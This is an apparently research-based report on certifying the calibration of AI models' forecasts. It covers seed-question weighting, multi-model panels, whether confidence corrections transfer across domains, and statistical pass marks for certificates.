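Cooke and colleagues found that the Classical Model's forecasts were often closer to the truth, even though its scoring doesn't depend on how close a median is. In their example, one seed question for a panel of 48 experts on food poisoning was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true figure was 200. A few very high figures pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533. When the analysts combined the experts' full distributions instead, the median was close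 to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

Across 570 forecasts, the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times the error with performance weights. The paper calls this a 65% reduction, but it is a reduction of 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced the error by 32%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining their full distributions, and weighting the experts by their scores added less.

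Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, gives another reason to avoid simple averages. Experts' errors include so many extreme values that an average may not stabilize as more experts join. An average of several AI models' estimates could have the same problem if one model occasionally gives an absurd figure.

### Experts on the Great Barrier Reef

Most of the evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied them to a study that used a different interview procedure. In that study, 58 experts in eight groups answered 13 questions by email about future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find.

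In Hemming and colleagues' study, performance weights again made the forecasts more informative without improving calibration. The median calibration score across the eight groups was 0.36 with equal weights and also with most versions of performance weights. The median information score rose from 1.14 to about 1.6 with the best versions. But, as they point out, they set the weights and tested them on the same 13 questions, so their results can't show whether the advantage would hold on new ones. Even on those 13 questions, some groups' performance-weighted point estimates were less accurate than a typical individual's.

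A small decision about how to handle zeros affected calibration more than the choice of weights did. The true answer to two questions was zero. The software requires the three quantiles to differ, so the researchers had replaced experts' low figures of zero with 0.00001. The true answer then fell below the interval, even for an expert who had correctly included zero. When the researchers changed the two true answers to 0.000011, the median calibration score rose above 0.53 for every method except averaging the quantiles. A certifier should settle such rules in a dry run, particularly for questions about rare events, where the answer will often be zero.

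### A panel of language models

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried a related method on AI models. They used subjects from MMLU, which has four options per question, and from the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Each model had to give a probability for every option. In each subject, 20% of the questions served as seeds and 80% as targets. They ran the experiment on five random splits and averaged the results.

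They call their method "Cooke weighting", but it uses neither Cooke's calibration score nor his information score. For each model and subject, it takes the average log score on the seeds, *s*, and gives the model a weight proportional to

exp(τ × s)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best models. The researchers set τ to 1 for their main results. If one model gives 80% to the right answer on every seed and another gives 40%, their weights are two thirds and one third.

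These weights are much more equal than Cooke's usually are. On MMLU-Pro, the overall log scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were −0.60 and −1.59, which would give Claude only about 2.7 times DeepSeek's weight. On a human panel, one expert's weight can easily be thousands of times another's. The log score also depends heavily on knowledge. A model that has no relevant knowledge and gives 25% to each of four options is perfectly calibrated but has a poor log score. The experiment therefore tests whether seeds can identify useful models, but it doesn't test Cooke's scores.

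The researchers tested three kinds of panel. One had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, which are strong models, though newer ones have since overtaken them. A mixed panel added Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The "contaminated" panels included artificial experts that the researchers designed to be unreliable.

With three strong models, the choice of method hardly affected accuracy. On MMLU, a majority vote scored 94.2% and the weighted panel scored 94.0%. On MMLU-Pro, the weighted panel scored 88.0% and Claude alone scored 87.8%.

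The mixed panel showed larger differences. An overconfident error here is a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence, and the table gives such errors as a share of all questions:

| Method, mixed panel | MMLU accuracy | MMLU overconfident errors | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 93.50% | 3.27% | 87.97% | 3.29% |
| Weighted by log score in each subject | 94.27% | 1.65% | 87.78% | 1.82% |
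| Weighted by accuracy in each subject | 92.72% | 1.75% | 85.30% | 1.82% |
| Majority vote | 92.27% | 3.20% | 84.22% | 4.97% |
| Equal average | 92.10% | 1.68% | 83.81% | 1.76% |

Weighting by log score beat equal weights by four percentage points on MMLU-Pro. But it only matched Claude alone, which scored 0.19 points higher, a difference smaller than the variation between random divisions. Using the seeds only to pick the best model would have given about the same accuracy without running the other six on the remaining questions.

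The panel made fewer overconfident errors than Claude, probably in part because averaging several models' probabilities lowers the confidence of nearly every answer, right or wrong. The equal average made slightly fewer such errors on MMLU-Pro despite being much less accurate. The weighted panel's expected calibration error on MMLU-Pro was 0.173, worse than Claude's 0.144. A panel that is right 88% of the time can be overconfident by at most 12 points on average, so an error of 17 points must include a good deal of underconfidence, which a certifier who looked only at overconfident errors would miss.

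The comparison with accuracy weighting may also be unfair. Zheng and Zhang appear to put accuracy through the same exponential formula, so accuracies of 88% and 62% give weights that differ by a factor of only 1.3, which is close to equal weighting. The log score may have done better because it spreads the weights further apart, not because it measures uncertainty. Comparing the methods, each at its best value of τ, would help settle this.

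### Specialists and corrupted experts

In the contaminated panels, artificial experts gave random probabilities, put high confidence on a wrong answer, or always chose the same option. As their share of the panel grew, majority votes became much less accurate, while the methods that used seeds were affected less. Scoring models separately in each subject was little better than using a single score for all subjects, because the artificial experts did badly in every subject.

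Zheng and Zhang then made artificial experts whose reliability depended on the subject. Specialists were highly accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere. Corrupted experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Each panel had five artificial experts and the three strong models. These are the accuracies on MMLU-Pro in the affected subjects:

| Subject and artificial experts | Equal average | One score for all subjects | Separate score for each subject |
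|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, specialists | 98.08% | 94.60% | 98.95% |
| Business, specialists | 97.94% | 88.43% | 100.00% |
| Economics, specialists | 93.48% | 90.22% | 96.44% |
| Economics, corrupted experts | 67.41% | 84.74% | 88.89% |

When the panel included specialists, using a single score for all subjects was worse than using no score. The single score gave the business specialist a low weight even on business questions, because of poor performance in other subjects. This is a good argument for certifying models domain by domain.

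Real models differed much less from subject to subject. Separate scores raised the mixed panel's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 86.99% to 87.78%, compared with a gain of more than 11 points for the artificial business specialists. The experiment shows that seed scores can be used to identify a specialist if there is one, but not that the models people use are specialized enough for this to matter often.

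Separate scores for each subject also need more seeds. With five seeds per subject, separate scores gave the mixed panel an accuracy of 85.85% on MMLU-Pro, below the 86.52% from a single score for all subjects. With 50 seeds per subject, separate scores gave 87.42% and a single score gave 86.78%. Five seeds can be enough to set useful weights, but they are far too few for a certificate.

Zheng and Zhang drew the seeds and targets at random from the same subject of the same benchmark, so the seeds were as representative of the targets as seeds can be, and both sets had the same format and style. Both benchmarks are public, so a model may have memorized part of one. Its seed score would then correctly predict a high target score, but neither score would show how it handles new questions. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not hold if the seeds don't reflect the targets.

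### When the targets are real work

A good score on benchmark questions may be weak evidence that a model will do real work well. Suppose two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks. A research group then gives both assignments from its own work, and its staff grade the results by hand. One model could still do much better than the other.

On a research assignment, for example, a model might stop at its first attempt or fail to pick out the key findings. A benchmark of short questions with fixed answers rarely reveals these faults.

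Such a difference wouldn't refute the assumption behind seed questions, because nobody chose the benchmarks to represent the group's work. But a buyer who relied on the index would have treated the two models as interchangeable. To cover this kind of work, a certifier would need seeds that are whole assignments, graded by people.

### Comparing the seeds with later answers

A certifier can often score an AI model's answers to the target questions themselves, which was possible in only two of the 45 early human studies. On the day of the test, the certifier can record the model's answers to the health planners' original questions about next winter's beds, keep them from anyone who grades the seeds, and score them after the winter, when the true figures arrive. Asking the model again later wouldn't be a fair substitute, since the developer might have updated it by then.

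Suppose the model's 90% intervals contained the truth for 90% of the 400 seeds but only 78% of 100 original questions. If all the questions were independent, the gap of 12 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would probably be real. But if the misses on any two questions within each set had a correlation of 0.01, the margin would be about 13 points, and chance could explain the whole gap. The certifier would then have to wait for more answers, preferably from another season.

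A real gap could arise because the original questions looked further ahead than the seeds, which would be a reason to limit the certificate to one-month forecasts. The planners may also have acted on the model's answers. If the model predicted a low vaccination rate and they responded with a successful campaign, the true rate could end up above the interval even though the forecast was sensible at the time. The certifier should ask what the planners did before counting such a case as a miss.

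Some questions never get an answer, and those that do may be easier than the rest. For example, hospitals with good records are more likely to report their figures, and their admissions may be easier to predict. The certifier should therefore choose the original questions at random on the day of the test and report how many still have no answer.

While waiting, the certifier can at least divide the seeds by date instead of at random. A certifier who fits a correction to the intervals on questions from October and November should test it on questions from January. A random division would put questions from the same weeks in both groups, so the correction could look reliable even if it stopped working when the flu season changed.

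## Testing whether a score carries over to another domain

Suppose the regional health planners' certifier has found that a model's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. One region's social care department then asks to use the same model to estimate how many care home places it will need next month. Although the questions look similar and nobody wants to pay for a second test, the certificate can cover social care only if the model's reliability in health planning is good evidence of its reliability in social care.

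Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI model's Cooke scores in one domain carry over to another. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on people and from studies in which engineers correct a model's stated confidence using questions from one domain and then apply the correction in another.

### Seed questions from outside the subject

Relevant seed questions can be hard to find, so researchers have tested whether analysts can weight human experts using questions from other subjects. They compared weights based on relevant and irrelevant seeds by scoring the combined forecasts on new questions. The two kinds of weights worked about equally well. Both gave a better combined score than equal weights, though not better calibration. But results on the seeds did not accurately predict results on new irrelevant questions, and the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different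 subjects.

These findings are compatible because weights depend only on how the experts compare with one another. Suppose two equally informative experts each answer 20 questions in their own field and 20 outside it, with their misses split evenly between the two ends of their 90% intervals:

| Questions | A's coverage | A's calibration score | B's coverage | B's calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
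| In their field | 80% | 0.62 | 50% | 0.00014 |
| Outside their field | 60% | 0.006 | 30% | 0.000000006 |

Either set of questions gives A more than 99.9% of the weight, so an analyst could use either to set the weights. But at a threshold of 0.05, A would pass on questions in the field and fail on questions outside it, so a certifier who tested A on one set and certified it for the other would be wrong.

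The researchers still advise analysts who can't find relevant seeds to use equal weights and look for other ways to improve the experts' judgments. A certifier can't fall back on equal weights, because they have no equivalent in certification.

### Training people in one subject

If good calibration were a general skill, training in one subject should help in others. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 54 current and recent petroleum students in Adelaide. The students gave 80% intervals for 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then sent 27 of them a personal report that compared their intervals with the true answers and advised them to give wider intervals. Everyone then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering,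 such as how much stiffer sandstone is than coal.

The trained students' coverage rose from 42% to about 60% on general knowledge and was about 50% on the petroleum questions, so nearly half of their improvement carried over. But the untrained students also covered about half of the true answers on every test, so the trained students did no better than they did on petroleum. The two comparisons give different results because the trained group happened to start slightly lower. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

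The study was an undergraduate project with a small sample, and the researchers moved two students who had failed a quiz on the training material into the untrained group. Earlier experiments that they review had broadly similar results. In a 1961 experiment, training improved calibration on a task people had not practised, but by less than on the one they had. In one from 1980, training helped with similar tasks but not with dissimilar ones.

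### Overconfidence and telling right from wrong

Calibration may carry over to a new domain even when the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not. Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019), in *Does domain matter?*, tested 136 people on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognizing emotions. People who resisted overconfidence in one task tended to resist it in the others, but people who were good at giving higher confidence to their right answers in one task were not reliably good at it in another. So a certifier who finds that a model's calibration carries over should still check its AUROC in the new domain, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

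Combining domains in one test can hide a failure of this kind. In an older experiment, students who had taken courses in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both subjects and rated how well they could judge inferences from each text. Their confidence matched their performance well across the two subjects, but within a subject the match was worse for students with more expertise in it. The researchers suggested that students based their confidence on whether they considered themselves experts in the subject rather than on how well they had understood the text.

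A model could do the same. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to every physics answer and 50% to every music answer, and is right at those rates. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 74%. Within either subject its AUROC is 50%, the same as chance, so a physicist couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

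A person has to notice that a lesson from one subject applies in another, but an engineer can apply a formula for correcting a model's confidence to any answer, whether or not the formula suits the domain. Two common formulas use the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the stated probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number, *T*. If *T* is 2, a stated probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Probabilities move towards 50% when *T* is above 1 and away from 50% when it is below 1.

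Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a number, *a*, and then adds another number, *b*:

corrected log odds = *a* × stated log odds + *b*

The extra number lets Platt scaling raise or lower all the probabilities together:

| Stated probability | Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 | Platt scaling, *a* = 0.5, *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 75% | 52% |

The engineer chooses *T*, or *a* and *b*, to give the best log score on answers already labeled right or wrong. If *a* is positive, neither formula changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. A model can therefore rank answers equally well in two domains and still need a different correction in each.

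### Thirteen judges in eight domains

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests most directly whether such corrections carry over. It studies judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and returned a number from 0 to 1, which the researchers treated as the probability that the model's answer was correct.

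The eight domains included school maths, reading comprehension, computer programming and summarizing conversations, with 40 questions in each. The researchers used 24 questions from one domain to fit a correction and tested it on 24 questions from another. They call each combination of a judge, an old domain and a new domain a transfer. Eight small judges gave 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. Four slightly larger judges added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the test of the eight small judges on answers from a different model added 448 more, for a total of 1,176.

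For comparison, the researchers also fitted corrections to 16 labelled answers from the new domain itself. They counted a transfer as harmful if the correction made the Brier score in the new domain worse. These are the results for the first 448 transfers:

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
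| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize the drop in harmful transfers from 34% to 9%, which involves changing both the formula and the labels. Most of the drop comes from the formula, since switching from Platt to temperature scaling cuts harmful transfers to 13% without any labels from the new domain.

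Platt scaling probably carries over badly because it learns how often answers in the old domain were correct. In a fifth of the fits, *a* was almost zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same probability. If 90% of the answers in the old domain were correct, that probability would be about 90%. In a new domain where only 30% are correct, the Brier score would be 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. When temperature scaling flattens the probabilities, it moves them all close to 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25 in any domain.

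This also makes the successes less impressive. The judges' raw Brier score averaged 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The best correction in the table brought it down to 0.243. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making the judges less confident about everything, which wouldn't help someone decide which answers to trust.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain did more harm to better judges. It made 55% of transfers worse for the four larger judges, whose Brier scores averaged 0.299 before correction. It worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.232 to 0.284. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new domain instead improved Sonnet's score to 0.180 and made none of its 56 transfers worse. But that correction doesn't depend on the old domain, so the 56 transfers are only eight cases, each counted seven times.

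The study has other limits. Twelve of the 13 judges have between one and nine billion parameters, and newer models now outperform Sonnet 4.5. Because each domain had only 40 questions, one lucky or unlucky answer could decide whether a transfer counted as harmful. The models that wrote the answers were tiny, and for summaries, another small model decided most of the labels. A fixed rule agreed with only about a third of those labels. The prompt also asked how correct each answer was, not how likely it was to be correct, which may explain some of the raw error. The result that probably matters most for a certifier held up when a different model wrote the answers. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new domain again did harm least often, in 5% of transfers, compared with 24% for Platt scaling from another domain.

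### When equal accuracy hides opposite results

Afrin and Shihab prove that a certifier can't determine from the accuracy gap alone whether a correction will carry over to another domain. The accuracy gap is their term for the difference in how often answers are correct in each domain.

Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. It does this in the old domain and in two new ones, A and B:

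| Domain | Correct, of those given 25% | Correct, of those given 75% | Correct overall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New domain A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New domain B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 1/2 |

In B, the judge's confidence is off by 50 percentage points for each half of the answers, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = ½. Yet the accuracy gap is zero in both new domains, and the judge's average confidence is 50% in all three. B is an extreme case because the judge ranks the answers backwards. If half of the answers in each group were correct, which seems more likely in practice, the gap would still be zero and the calibration error would be ¼.

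A second proof shows that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without labels from it or an assumption about how it resembles the old one. Suppose every answer in the new domain looks the same to the certifier and gets the same score from the judge, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Without labels, the certifier can't tell which, and has to choose one corrected probability. Choosing 50% gives an error of 25 points in either case, and any other choice gives a larger error in one of them. This would be true even with thousands of unmarked questions from the social care department.

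In the experiments, the accuracy gap only weakly predicted how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. It would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if the researchers had calculated the gap partly from the same labels used to measure the outcome. The judge's raw Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new domain was a better predictor for both sets of answers.

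### A formal test that rarely detects harm

The average calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If 50% of the answers in the new domain are correct and the average corrected confidence is 70%, the error is at least 20 percentage points. Afrin and Shihab used this fact to build a test that can show that a correction has failed, but not that it has succeeded, because a correction can fail even when average confidence equals accuracy, as in domain B.

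The test allows for chance by subtracting several margins of error, each equal to

√(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n))

where K is the number of corrections under test, δ is the tolerable chance of error and *n* is the number of labels in the domain. With six corrections and a 5% chance of error, 16 labels give a margin of 0.44, which is too large to detect anything. Getting the margin down to 0.05 takes 1,266 labels per domain.

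On simulated data, the researchers counted how often the test detected corrections with a true calibration error above 0.10:

| Labels in each domain | Faulty corrections detected |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0% |
| 512 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 12.8% |

The test rejected nothing with the labels available in the real experiments. The researchers conclude that a certifier with few labels should use them to fit a new correction rather than to run the test.

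The test is weak partly because it compares accuracy and average confidence between the two domains, and so subtracts four margins for the old domain and two for the new one. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the six margins add up to 0.33. A certifier who has labels from the new domain can instead compare accuracy with average confidence within that domain, which requires only two margins, or 0.11. This comparison follows from the same inequality and never gives a weaker result. For a single correction chosen in advance, an ordinary confidence interval would be narrower still, at about five percentage points either way with 400 independent labels, if the differences between confidence and outcome have a standard deviation of 0.5. The certifier should also compare low-confidence and high-confidence answers separately, each against their own accuracy, which would expose a domain like B.

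### When a different mix is the only change

One way to do without new labels is to assume that the new domain contains the same kinds of question as the old one, only in different proportions, and that the chance of a correct answer to each kind stays the same. The certifier can then give more weight to the kinds that are more common in the new domain, which statisticians call importance weighting. Applying a new operational profile to old test results works in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that importance weighting gives the right expected score if the assumption holds and the certifier knows the true proportions.

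They confirmed this with artificial data in which only the mix changed. Weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same score as using the true proportions. On the real domains, weighting made no difference. Their program could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly from the wording alone, so the old domain had almost no questions like the new one's to weight more heavily.

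A correction that assumed only the overall share of correct answers had changed did worse and was harmful in 49% of transfers. A certifier can therefore use weighting to extend a certificate to another hospital that gets more questions about infectious diseases and fewer about beds, if nothing else differs. Weighting can't extend the certificate to care homes if the original test had no questions about them.

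### Corrections that carried over

Some other 2026 studies are more encouraging. Yeh, Dong and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use Platt scaling to correct a model's confidence, then have a language model rewrite the answer with phrases that match the corrected figure. They fitted the correction on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two. The sets were MMLU (exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

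Corrections from another set reduced calibration error for every pair of sets, on average over five open-weight models. The reductions were 30% to 62% when the researchers measured confidence by agreement across repeated answers, and 12% to 47% when they measured it by how confident the original answer sounded. Three small language models judged how confident the answers sounded.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the differences to how overconfident the models were on each set. Average confidence, judged by how the answers sounded, exceeded accuracy by about 5 percentage points on MMLU, 29 on SQuAD 2.0 and 36 on TruthfulQA. A correction fitted on MMLU reduced the error on TruthfulQA by only 12%, because the adjustment it made was small. A correction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 reduced it by 35%, close to the 40% from one fitted on TruthfulQA itself. The models were overconfident on all three sets, so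 a correction fitted on one set at least moved confidence in the right direction on another. The study doesn't show what would happen in a domain where a model was underconfident.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a small separate network to predict whether a model's answer was right from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while writing the answer. Their method, CoCal, trains this predictor on the answers that the main model produced while it was itself learning to solve about 40,000 maths problems. They then used the predictor on factual questions, without retraining it. The main model was Qwen3-8B:

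| Method | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Same predictor, trained only on the finished model's answers | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| RLCR, which trains the model to state its confidence | 0.105 | 0.354 |
| DCPO, which does the same in another way | 0.139 | 0.483 |

CoCal and RLCR were almost equally well calibrated on maths, but RLCR's calibration error on factual questions was more than three times CoCal's. RLCR's average confidence stayed at about 60%, while its accuracy fell from 54% on maths to 31% on factual questions. A certifier who saw only the maths results would have had no reason to prefer CoCal.

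CoCal's error also varied around its average. It was 0.03 on one set of factual questions and 0.14 on another, where CoCal was underconfident. From maths to factual questions, its ability to tell right from wrong answers fell much more than its calibration did, with the best AUROC of its two versions dropping from 0.90 to 0.73. Dentakos and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. When Ni and colleagues applied the predictor to versions of the model trained by other methods, it worked less consistently on those trained longest with RLCR, probably because that training had changed the model's internal states more. The method also needs access to those states, which most developers of closed models don't give to outsiders.

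### Corrections that worked in only one direction

Even two sets of maths questions can need very different corrections. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a harder set, GSMHard. They used the probabilities of the tokens in each final answer as the model's confidence. To correct it, they tried scaling formulas and isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape as long as higher original confidence never leads to lower corrected confidence.

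Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the GSM8K problems right and 35% of the GSMHard problems. These are its calibration errors with isotonic regression:

| Test questions | No correction | Correction from the other set | Correction from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |

The correction from GSM8K, the easier set, helped on GSMHard, but the correction from GSMHard did harm on GSM8K. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If the model reports 99% confidence on every problem, its confidence is 17 points too high on GSM8K and 64 points too high on GSMHard. A correction from GSM8K lowers it to 82%, which reduces the error on GSMHard from 64 points to 47. A correction from GSMHard lowers it to 35%, which changes the error on GSM8K from 17 points too high to 47 points too low.

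Even in the direction where transfer helped, the remaining error was 0.41, which is far too large for a certificate. In these studies, "transfer" usually means that a correction borrowed from another domain is better than none, but a certificate requires the result to be good enough to use.

Using a correction fitted to another model was riskier. A correction fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's error on the same problems from 0.17 to 0.62 with isotonic regression, and to 0.82 with a scaling formula. The second figure equals Llama's accuracy, which implies that the correction reduced its confidence to almost zero. Qwen's raw confidence was nearly always close to 100%, so the correction was probably fitted on few lower values. But on GSMHard, Qwen's correction helped Llama a great deal. Ma and colleagues recommend that the questions used to fit a correction match both the model and the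 difficulty of the domain.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a clearer boundary between domains. Kale trained predictors on the internal states of five open-weight models to estimate, before a model answered, whether it would be right. The study used nine sets of questions, three each for factual recall, logic and maths. Predictors trained on some sets still worked on a new set from the same domain, best for factual recall and worst for maths. They did substantially worse when the domain changed, for example from factual recall to maths.

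CoCal's predictor carried over better than Kale's, although both studies read a model's internal states. Either of two differences could explain this. CoCal's predictor reads those states after the model has written its answer, and it learned from far more answers than Kale's, which had at most 500 training examples in the transfer tests. Nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

### Extending a certificate to care homes

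In these studies, corrections carry over best when the model is the same, the two domains are about equally difficult for it, and its confidence is wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount in both. Simple corrections seem safer than flexible ones when there are few labels. Training on a large and varied set of answers may also help, although the evidence for this comes mainly from CoCal.

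The certifier can check some of these conditions without new labels, such as whether the model and prompt are the same. But comparing difficulty, or the size and direction of the error, requires labelled answers from the new domain. A certifier with enough labelled answers to show that an old correction will work there usually has enough to fit a new one. HIP-LLM assumes that results in one domain should not change the estimate for another. This may be too strict for closely related domains, but it is the safer starting point for a certificate.

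For the care home questions, the certifier could apply the health planners' correction unchanged and collect 100 new questions with known answers. Suppose the corrected 90% intervals contain the truth for 78 of them. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 69% to 85%, so the health certificate doesn't extend to care homes. If the corrected intervals contain the truth for 88, the confidence interval runs from 80% to 93%. The correction may well have carried over, but coverage could also be ten points too low.

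Telling 90% coverage from 80% takes about 130 independent questions in each domain, however many domains have already been certified. Earlier tests can still save work, because the certifier already has a prompt, a question format and a correction to try. If the old correction passes on the new questions, the certifier doesn't need to collect more to fit another. If it fails, the certifier can use those questions to fit a new correction, but then needs fresh ones to test it.

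## Setting the pass mark and writing the certificate

If the certifier passed every model with a calibration score above 0.05, an overconfident model could pass a short test and fail a longer one. Its developer would therefore ask for as few questions as possible.

A high calibration score means only that the answers gave no strong reason to reject the model's probabilities. Tests of computer simulations have the same problem. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out that if a test starts from the assumption that the model is acceptable, the model is more likely to pass a weaker test. Robinson (2019), in *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics*, warns that such tests can spuriously validate a model when there is too little data. Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that non-rejection in their own test for failed corrections does not amount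 to approval.

Robinson and Froese recommend equivalence tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the model is unacceptable. The model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. They tried this on a forest growth model, using a large database of field measurements. A certifier can do the same with a confidence bound.

### Requiring a lower bound

Before the test, the certifier chooses the lowest coverage that users could accept. The model passes only if the lower bound on its coverage is at least that high. With a one-sided 95% bound, a model that falls short of the requirement has at most about a 5% chance of passing. Wilson's formula for the bound is

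lower bound = (s + z²/2n − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the share of true answers inside the intervals, n is the number of independent questions and z is 1.645.

Suppose the requirement is 85%. A model whose intervals contain the truth for 184 of 200 questions, or 92%, has a lower bound of 88% and passes. If it scored 46 of 50, also 92%, it would fail because the lower bound would be 83%. No model could pass with ten questions, because even a perfect score would give a lower bound of only 79%.

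The requirement has to be lower than the 90% that the intervals promise. A model with a true coverage of exactly 90% would have only about a 5% chance of proving that its coverage is at least 90%, however long the test. A requirement of 85% gives a sound model some room:

| Questions | True answers inside the intervals needed to pass | Chance of passing if true coverage is 85% | Chance of passing if true coverage is 90% |
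|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 5% | 25% |
| 200 | 179 | 4% | 65% |
| 470 | 413 | 4% | 94% |

A model just below the required standard has about the same small chance of passing however long the test is. A shorter test now mainly lowers the chance that good models pass, so their developers have a reason to pay for more questions.

Coverage doesn't show whether the misses are balanced, so the certifier could also require that no more than 10% of true answers lie above the intervals and no more than 10% below them. If the 16 misses in the 200-question test were split evenly, the upper bound for each end would be 7%, and the model would meet this requirement. If all 16 true answers were above the intervals, the upper bound for that end would be 12%, and the model would fail. A very low calibration score is still a useful warning to look for a fault in the four bins.

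### Keeping out vague answers

A model can meet any coverage requirement by giving very wide intervals, and a correction that widens the intervals can have the same effect. The certificate therefore also needs a minimum information score.

The certifier can measure information against the distribution of past figures. A model that always repeats the 5%, 50% and 95% points of that distribution scores zero. Suppose instead that a model's 90% intervals take in only 45% of the past figures, with half of those on each side of its median and the rest split equally between the two ends. Its information score is

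2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.225) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.275) = 0.45

This minimum would be reasonable if planners need intervals about half as wide, in this sense, as those they could get from old records. The burden of proof should be the same as for coverage. If the scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the test is equivalent to 80 independent questions, the lower bound is 0.62 − 1.645 × 0.8/√80 = 0.47, so the model passes.

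Adding requirements doesn't make an undeserved certificate more likely. A model that falls short of any one requirement has at most about a 5% chance of passing the test for it, so its chance of passing every test is no higher. But adding requirements does make a good model more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of two tests, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing both.

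### Testing many models or domains

The chance of at least one undeserved pass grows with the number of tests a certifier runs. Suppose a certifier tests 20 models, or one model in 20 domains, and true reliability is just below the standard in every case. If each test has a 5% chance of giving a pass and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, and z rises from 1.645 to 2.807. The chance of any undeserved pass is then at most about 5%, even if the results are related. The model with 184 of 200 true answers inside its intervals now has a lower bound of 84.9%, so it fails by one question.

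This correction makes tests longer. The table shows how many independent questions give a model with 90% coverage a 95% chance of meeting the 85% requirement:

| Domains | Chance of error allowed in each | Questions in each | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 470 | 470 |
| 5 | 1% | 700 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 900 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,100 | 110,000 |

The number for each domain rises slowly, so most of the cost comes from having many domains in the first place.

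Whether the correction is worth this drawback depends on how people use the certificates. If a hospital chose one model and one domain before the test, a model that falls just short has a 5% chance of passing, whatever else the certifier tested. Someone who browses a register of certificates needs to know what share of them are undeserved, which depends on how good the candidates were. Suppose 100 models apply, every good one passes, and the rest fall just short. If 80 are good, the certifier would expect to issue about one undeserved certificate among 81. If only ten are good, it would expect about 4.5 among 14.5, or 31%.

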